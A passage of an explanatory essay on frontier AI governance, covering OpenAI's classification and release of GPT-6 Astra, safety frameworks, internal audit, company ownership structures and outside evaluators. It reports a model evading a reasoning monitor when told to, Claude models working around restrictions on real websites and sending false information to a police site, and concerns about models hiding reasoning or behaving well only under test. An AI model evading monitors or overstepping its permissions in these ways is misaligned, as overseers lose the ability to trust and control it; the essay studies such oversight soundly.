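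Without waiting for proof of its suspicion, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules and extended automated monitoring to every use of the model with tools. A mistaken pause would lose some weeks of work, but waiting could have meant training a model with strong hacking abilities under controls meant for a weaker one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. Staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers a top-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule resembles the error budget in Google's reliability engineering because nobody has to win an argument before the work stops.

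Further testing took most of August. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model failed to exploit one of the assigned flaws and instead got in through a different one from its training data. The testers therefore assembled 20 flaws too new to have been in that data. Astra did well on these too, and found two unreported flaws. In another test, experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a test build of a browser after 29 hours, and needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version.

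The security company Irregular got less clear-cut results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which involve real software and hardware, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still classified Astra as Critical, though it could have cited the words "many hardened" in its threshold to keep the model at High, where the framework demands less. This is decent evidence that the framework can lead to a classification that is inconvenient for the developer.

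The biology results depended more on how OpenAI scored the answers, especially refusals. OpenAI used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting to judge whether Astra had reached High, and Astra passed the threshold on three. In one of those three, Astra answered 63% of questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge correctly, against an expert baseline of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of them. OpenAI took the cautious approach of counting every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%, and it treated the model as High.

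For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests with three new ones, and acknowledged that setting thresholds for them was difficult. It chose preliminary thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. On a task of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, for example, Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60 (a perfect score is 1). Astra also scored below the thresholds on the other three tests. The gaps are mostly wide enough to be reassuring, but the 0.60 threshold is an informed guess for a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one, and no one can calibrate it against real events.

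OpenAI then had to decide whether its protections were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for its predecessor, and four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The company restricted the most advanced cyber functions to vetted users and added a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour. But Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there, and it sometimes evaded monitoring when testers told it to. OpenAI responded that these failures occurred mostly when testers had asked for them, and that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

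The Safety Advisory Group received an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and the leadership found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced this conclusion on 1 September, and the model came out two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. The system card's chapter on preparedness summarises the safeguards report but does not include the wording of the group's recommendation or any disagreement within the group. The standard itself, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, is not quantified. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already identified this gap in the framework's current version. It considered the framework clearly better than the old one, but objected that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so that it "isn't much of a commitment". Outsiders can check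 much of the reasoning behind Astra's classification as a Critical model, but far less of the reasoning behind the decision to release it.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria were adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

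The criteria come from industries with decades of practice, so low scores are not surprising. Comparing companies with what other AI developers already promise is more informative. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median. The gap was wider in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best was 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

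A low governance score is surprising for a large company, because governance is the part of risk management that carries over most easily from other industries. Microsoft, for instance, scored only 25% on the risk executive criterion. One possible explanation is that an established company already has auditors and risk officers for its whole business and saw no need to describe them in a document about AI. Another is that those people exist but have no say over model releases. Editing the document would fix the first problem, but the second requires giving someone authority over releases. The scores cannot settle which explanation is right, because Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, which they acknowledge may not reflect practice. The scores also predate the versions of these documents that Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2026.

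Stelling and colleagues are more concerned about the frameworks' wording than about the missing offices. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say or a veto. The researchers conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. Astra fits that description, because the framework organised weeks of expensive work inside OpenAI but gave nobody outside the company the right to demand a different result.

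### When a company rewrites its own rules

Stricter wording would help only as long as it stayed in force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained about the firmest promise any frontier developer had made. It described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a version that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

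Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models or influence policy. Stopping alone would then leave the world less safe.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion holds only if rivals keep going when one company stops, those rivals are less careful, and the company's presence at the frontier does enough good to outweigh the danger its own next model adds. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it dropped the promise before anything had tested it. Every other developer can reason the same way. According to Fortune, OpenAI's 2025 revision allowed it to consider releasing a model with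 critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. If each company's limits depend on what its competitors do, one reckless release can loosen them all, as Stelling and colleagues warned.

The company had a decent case for withdrawing a promise it no longer expected to keep. Leaving it in place would have been what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, a gap between formal policy and actual practice. But a definite promise also gives people a specific commitment to cite if the company falls short, as OpenAI's pledge of computing power for its Superalignment team did.

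Anthropic replaced it with other measures. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. That condition will seldom hold in a close race. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but it explicitly does not regard the goals as hard commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one success, an automated system for finding jailbreaks that matched the company's bug bounty participants in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 deadline.

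On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the February change. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark. That range suggests that the complaint about inconsistency doesn't depend on any one view of AI risk, though it can't show that a unilateral pause would have made anyone safer.

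Later that month Anthropic slowed down anyway. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei postponed the start of the next model's main training from November to January to improve security and alignment standards first. He described the delay as a precaution that no incident had prompted, and the company might extend it. A developer can therefore pause without having promised to, but outsiders have no rule for judging whether January is too early or whether the next chief executive would do the same. Anthropic may provide such a rule, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy on the pace of development.

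Revising a framework can be necessary. A company that had frozen its framework in 2023 would now be relying on tests that every new model passes. In August, while still applying its framework to Astra, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company called the old framework obsolete, but OpenAI's post only proposes an approach that extends beyond it.) Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This process is stricter than the one for an ordinary release, and the company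 publishes a log of the changes. But the company alone still has the power to amend the rules that are supposed to restrain it, and laws that require companies to follow their own frameworks do not by themselves remove that power.

### Protecting internal safety bodies

If the company keeps that power, one response is to strengthen the people inside it who might object. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, suggests modelling internal safety bodies on the US Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank earns its own income. A president who wants lower interest rates before an election therefore cannot order them.

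Caputo wrote about the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, under which the chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and nothing protected members from removal. The board could veto the leadership's decisions, but it learned of dangers through the advisory group and the Preparedness team, both of which the chief executive controlled. The advisory group could also recommend doing nothing about a risk it decided was not a real problem. Caputo proposes that the board ratify appointments, protect members from dismissal, and set aside money for their work that does not depend on the company's growth.

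This is a good diagnosis, and the remedy fits it, because a member who cannot be fired for bad news is more likely to report it, and a board that hears bad news early has a better chance of using its veto. Caputo accepts that the arrangement would slow decisions and divert resources from useful products. A protected group might also become too cautious, since it would be blamed for a disaster but lose nothing from a delay. That risk seems tolerable for a committee that only gives advice.

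The comparison with government is weaker when it comes to how long the protection would last. A president cannot abolish an independent agency alone because Congress created it by statute, whereas a company's safety committee exists because of a company document. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams, and protection against dismissal is of little use to someone whose committee no longer exists. Caputo points out that OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of the board was leaving. To survive that sort of pressure, the protections would have to be set out in something the chief executive and a friendly board could not easily change, such as a law or a binding contract. Caputo concedes that outside regulation would be necessary in any case.

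Money is also harder to ring-fence at an AI developer than at a central bank, because safety testing needs computing power as well as staff. One measured part of the automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, and OpenAI describes that as only a partial account. If the fund covered only salaries, the safety group would still have to ask the head of research for the computing power to test a model that the head of research is responsible for.

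## Internal audit, boards and ownership structures

Board members who don't work at a company give it only part of their time, and most of what they know about it comes from the executives they supervise, who may tell them what they would like to hear. Caputo's proposal to protect a safety committee from dismissal would help, but someone still has to check whether the committee and the staff below it are informing the board accurately. Most listed companies, and banks in particular, employ internal auditors for this. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should do the same. As far as he could tell from public information, none of the frontier developers had internal auditors when he wrote.

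### The three lines model

Companies usually fit internal auditors into the three lines model, the Institute of Internal Auditors' scheme for dividing up risk work. The first line is the people who make the product and manage its risks. The second is specialists who advise, monitor and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in the work, is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Outside auditors and regulators are not part of any line.

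Suppose a developer has a rule that models must not reach live websites during tests. The engineers who build a test are in the first line and are responsible for blocking the connection. A security team in the second line reviews each request for an exception and can object to it. The internal auditors might pick 50 of last quarter's tests at random and search the network logs for connections that should have failed. If they find six and the engineers had reported only two of them, the board learns that the block sometimes fails and that the reports it has been relying on omitted two-thirds of the failures in the sample.

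Safety teams at AI developers are hard to place in this scheme. An alignment researcher who changes a model's training data does first-line work, while a tester who can object to a launch does second-line work. Since July 2026, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety has overseen both kinds of safety work. A board needs a separate source of information more when the same manager oversees both the work and the people who challenge it.

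The model guarantees little by itself. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk department as its second line and, as banks generally do, internal auditors, but it still collapsed.

### Auditing the controls

Schuett uses "internal audit" more narrowly than people who apply it to any check a company carries out on itself, including tests of its models. A model test measures what a model does, for instance how many requests for help with malware it refuses. An internal auditor in Schuett's sense examines the arrangements around the test, such as who chose the requests, whether customers get the same filter that the testers used, and whether anyone lowered the pass mark after seeing the score. In a company with both posts, the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the risk estimates it gets from the chief risk officer.

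Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's tests may mislead its board. Staff may never have tested for a particular ability, so auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and find out which tests other developers run. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use, and auditors could check this by trying to predict later results from earlier ones. The people who test a model during training are often the people who built it and want to release it, so auditors could attend their discussions and question convenient interpretations. Tests also show how a model behaves but not why, and a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Schuett suggests that technically skilled auditors could look for such deception themselves, though this would be research as much as auditing.

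His case is strongest for safety frameworks. A pause is expensive, so the staff who judge whether safeguards are adequate have a strong incentive to decide that they are. Outsiders could not check most of the reasoning behind OpenAI's decision that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient. An internal auditor could have attended the meetings, interviewed anyone who disagreed and read the drafts. About once a year, an outsider checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. That covers part of an internal auditor's job, but an internal auditor would also ask whether the procedures work.

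Auditors would slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an auditor who found flaws in its methods might have added weeks or months. He argues that such delays can be in a company's own interest, and cites the 9% fall in Alphabet's share price, which cut its market value by about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak support for his argument, because a risk auditor would not normally check a chatbot's facts before a demonstration.

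Capture is a more serious problem. Auditors formally answer to the board, but senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, so Schuett also wants outside auditors. Audit quality also depends on the individual auditors, and few people know both frontier AI and auditing, which has traditionally concentrated on finance. He suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. Without that knowledge, an auditor can confirm that someone ran a test for dangerous capabilities but not that the test could have found any. The audit would then show whether the company followed its policy, but not whether the methods in the policy serve their purpose.

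The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. The findings are mostly correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors. Researchers can also count fraud and accounting errors because these tend to be discovered eventually, but nobody has a comparable count of the dangerous abilities that AI developers have missed.

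### Scope, sourcing, frequency and access

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) goes through the practical choices, starting with what to audit. Model-level audits check whether dangerous-capability tests and filters reflect how a model really behaves. System-level audits cover the technology and procedures around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of model weights. Governance-level audits cover who may approve a release, who may override a decision and how bad news reaches the board.

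Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways round the safeguards. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and longest-lasting because governance structures change infrequently. That premise is doubtful for this industry. OpenAI keeps reorganising its safety teams, and Anthropic revised its scaling policy several times in 2026, so a governance audit from January could have been out of date by August.

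A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favour a combination in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists. An in-house team exposes fewer secrets, while an outside firm is more easily seen as independent. Combining them also lets the company give different people different levels of access.

The traditional annual audit is too infrequent for AI developers. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, which means about three releases between audits. They recommend varying the frequency by subject, from yearly reviews to continuous automated checks. More frequent audits keep the findings current but take more time from the people being audited.

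Auditors could see only organisation charts and policies. With more access, they could also see internal reports, staff interviews and incident records, and with the most access, the test results, logs and code themselves. Each increase in access gives the board better evidence but creates another way for secrets to leak. Secure rooms, time limits and tiers of access reduce that risk. Gomez and colleagues propose a design but do not test it, so it is unknown how much an auditor would find at each level. The EU's code of practice asks companies to assign responsibility for this sort of assurance but lets them decide how to organise it.

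### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise to President Donald Trump that included checks of this kind. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

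Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers. The first is a set of controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from entering outside systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal audit team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

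The four layers match the three lines model less closely than their numbering suggests. The internal checking team resembles internal audit, but the outside auditor has its own layer, whereas the three lines model places outside auditors beyond the company's lines. No layer clearly corresponds to the specialists who advise and challenge engineers during the work. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't mention any requirement that the checking team be independent of the executives who run the controls, so a company might assign the checking to its existing safety staff and have no third line.

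The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei called it only "a start". The one-page text mentions that laws might follow, but neither Basu nor Infosecurity Magazine mentions a deadline, a standard for deciding whether a control works, a duty to publish findings or a penalty for doing nothing. Neither says who would choose and pay the outside auditors, which greatly affects how such audits work in practice. A board committee can question executives and judge their answers, so it meets much of Bovens's test. But it belongs to the company, and neither account mentions any right for outsiders to ask whether the committee has ever met.

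A committee of this kind could still be useful. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, the warnings had already reached people senior enough to act on them. An auditor who reported to the board could have bypassed those executives and taken the warnings to the directors.

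### Anthropic's review of unintended model actions

Before the signing, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed testing incidents in which models reached outside systems. Ten days after the signing, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

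In one of the incidents, in July, a Claude model sent false information to a police website, which marked the message as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The review is good evidence for internal checks, since Anthropic held the records of what its models had done and an outsider would have struggled to connect messages on several unrelated websites. It also shows how late such a check can come. The two months include both the time Anthropic took to notice the action and the time it took to tell anyone. An auditor would want to separate them, because the first concerns monitoring and the second concerns how staff pass on bad news. Anthropic also judged the severity of its own incidents. In June, before there was anything to investigate, an internal auditor could have asked whether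 the company would notice such an action within a day.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Whether a board acts on bad news depends partly on who chose its members. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis explains the appeal of this legal form using Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation.

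Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to this legal form. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a gradually increasing number of directors. This is meant to let people with no financial stake in the company choose some of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026. The trustees, who choose their own successors, were the health executive Neil Shah, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

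Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share offering, describes the trust's power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A separate share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders hold the other 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders however many shares they buy.

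The trust has less control over the board than its majority suggests. It elects three of the seven directors by itself, and the founders effectively choose another three. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them. The founders are expected to control this committee. If the trust's directors and the founders' directors disagreed, the deciding vote would therefore belong to someone acceptable to both the trust and the founders. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor quoted in DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, considers the trust's authority "watered down", though he doesn't think the changes fundamentally alter how the company is governed.

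Even under the old rules, the trust had less influence than it could have had, because the trustees had not used their right to appoint a majority of the board. Shortly before the offering, the blogger loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a resignation in May. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

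The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, so the trustees would have to elect directors who were prepared to do it. The trust does not manage releases either, but it must approve any risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board's safety and risk committee consisted in October of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because both have other careers, they would need good internal auditors to check what the company's executives told them.

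The founders could also get rid of the trust, though NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, had complained that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust and that the details were unpublished. The offering documents addressed part of that complaint. Requiring all seven founders to agree is a substantial barrier, but it protects the trust much better from investors than from united founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks like a sound body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

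Delaware's public benefit statute lets shareholders sue a listed company for balancing profit and purpose badly if they hold at least 2% of its shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. It gives no such right to people who are merely affected by the company. A case is also hard to win because the purpose is vague. Jill Fisch, a law professor quoted in HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, calls the meaning of socially responsible AI "really contestable". An investor who loses money because Anthropic delays a model has an obvious reason to complain. A pension fund that wants more caution could also sue, but it would have to show that the directors had failed to strike a balance, and the law largely leaves that balance to them.

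### OpenAI's foundation and the state attorneys general

OpenAI's current structure dates from October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change in return for certain undertakings. The Delaware attorney general's statement of no objection lists the main ones. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

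The Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, belongs to the foundation. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. Kolter attends the company's board meetings as an observer, not a member. Otherwise, the two boards were barely separate at the start, because nearly all of the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board. A director who approved a product on one board would have had to change position to block it on the other.

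| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors | The trust elects three alone and nominates a fourth; the founders effectively choose three | The foundation appoints all of them |
| Who chooses the people with that power | The trustees elect their successors | The foundation's directors elect their successors |
| What an oversight body can block | The trust must approve some risk reports but has no general veto over releases | The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
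| Who can sue | Shareholders with a large enough holding | Shareholders with a large enough holding, and attorneys general in their role as supervisors of the charity |

OpenAI's arrangement is closer to accountability in Bovens's sense because the attorneys general are outside the company, have received undertakings from it, and can ask a court to act. No public official has the same relationship with Anthropic's trust. But attorneys general are lawyers with many other duties, and they would probably notice a plan to abolish the safety committee more readily than a committee that approved everything submitted to it.

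### The 2023 board crisis and the power of equity

OpenAI's earlier board had even fewer formal constraints. Its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and investors could not vote them out. In November 2023 they fired Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, campaigned against the decision. Altman returned five days later, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned.

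Nobody had legally overruled the board, but nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which would have left the directors with little to govern. Employees wanted their chief executive back, and they also had money to lose because the firing put at risk a company valued at more than $80 billion. The directors reportedly believed that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett is cautious about those reports and doubts that anyone can tell what internal audit would have changed. Internal audit might at least have given the directors evidence to show the staff, who had heard little more than that the board had lost confidence in Altman.

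Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, sees a similar weakness at Anthropic. He told NPR that if the trust's directors wanted to delay a model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights. Both groups have large financial stakes in the company. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each, though the distribution is surely uneven. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, their equity would lose $23 billion in value. Each founder holds a stake worth more than $20 billion and would keep over $4 billion even after giving away 80% of it, as the founders have promised to do.

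Even without greed, staff with most of their savings in one company may sincerely find the case for release more convincing, as managers under pressure do. Investors, whatever their voting rights, can add to the pressure by refusing to fund the next round of computing power. Both groups therefore have influence that a charter can't remove.

But equity holders don't always want the same thing. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before the 2023 crisis, some of them over its attitude to safety, and DT Next reports that some Anthropic employees want the company to train new models more slowly. Researchers who can threaten to leave for a rival can demand caution as well as speed. During the crisis, the staff's loyalty to Altman and their financial interest both favoured his return, so it is unclear which mattered more.

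When investors asked whether Anthropic could suffer the same crisis, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. The company's defenders argue that a sudden rupture is less likely mainly because the trust has a limited role. It elects directors, who have duties to shareholders as well as to the mission, and it cannot fire staff. These limits may also mean that the trust rarely insists on anything. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said that stability was a key aim but that she still thought a repeat was possible.

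The other defence is that founder control protects the mission from the stock market. A fund that wants faster releases cannot vote out the directors, and Todd Underwood, a former Anthropic engineering leader, told DT Next that the company would choose safety over making money. There is some support for this, since Anthropic announced a delay to its next main training run in the month it listed its shares. But management made that decision, and no account of it suggests that the trust had to compel it. Founder control works as a safeguard as long as the founders want caution, and Tallarita worries about what happens when they don't.

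OpenAI's old board could only keep Altman or remove him, and his removal set off a fight over the whole company. Its present safety committee can hold back a single model for a month, which would harm employees and investors much less and give them less reason to fight. Anthropic's trustees have no general power to delay a model. If they wanted a delay that the founders opposed, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected or start replacing them, and they would need the nominating committee's consent to replace the seventh director.

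## Outside evaluators: access, payment and publication

Founders and employees who hold shares in a developer may lose money when it delays a model. Outside evaluators usually hold no shares, so they have less reason to play down a problem. But they need the developer to give them access, and often need its permission to publish. How useful their findings are depends on who chose the evaluators, what they could see, who paid them, who controlled what they published and what happened when they found a problem.

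### Levels of access

When an evaluator can use only the finished product, the developer's filters may hide what the underlying model can do, and request limits may leave too few answers for reliable statistics. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time to test it.

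With black-box access, evaluators send requests to the model and read its answers, sometimes along with the reasoning it writes out first. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, which lets evaluators examine the activity inside the network and retrain the model, for instance to find out whether it has abilities that its safety training conceals.

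Grey-box access can reveal behaviour that black-box testing misses. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in every thousand attempts on average. A black-box evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). A grey-box evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities can read off the 0.1% directly.

Access can include information such as training data, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. The time allowed for testing ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days, but evaluators often get only days. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

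Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

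The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and the three levels are an attempt to define it.

Giving evaluators more access creates risks and extra work for the developer. Evaluators can use a model's output probabilities to work out its size and design, and people who assess several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Staff also have to set up and supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as secure reading rooms, temporary accounts and a dedicated liaison officer. This is plausible, but they base it on practice in those industries, not on a trial at an AI developer.

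MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which an evaluation group called AVERI tested Google's Gemini without showing Google the questions or receiving the model's weights. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The method can keep both sides' secrets during a test, although AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and neither side published a safety score, so the public learned nothing from the trial about how safe Gemini is.

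### From confidential tests to published reviews

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release in early 2023. It could not retrain GPT-4 and did not have the final version that OpenAI released. Confidentiality agreements covered the work, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. There was also no formal expectation that the results would affect the release. When people started to describe METR as an auditor, it objected that the tests were informal pilots or research collaborations and did not provide meaningful oversight.

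By 2025 METR had access to much more information. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR mainly checked the company's reasoning, but also drew on its own earlier tests of Claude models.

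Almost none of the information METR received would have been available to an outsider with black-box access. Anthropic gave METR the full text of the report, sample data from earlier tests, and a critical review by an in-house team that looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, interviewed key employees, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on.

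METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with some steps of the argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the claim did not specify which tasks counted as complex, and that a model might follow simple bad motives without writing them down. An early draft of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

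Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what Anthropic had removed from the published report. METR compared the two versions and considered how much was missing, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the balance between secrecy and openness was fair, and whether anything missing affected its disagreements with the company. It found the cuts reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added that it had given an outside party an estimate of how much more computation it used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. The published report does not include the figure.

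This arrangement depends on the developer's honesty. METR has acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a company that tried to game the review.

METR (2026) had similar access to Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed versions from February and March and published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed. This let readers see how METR's assessment changed as Anthropic revised the report.

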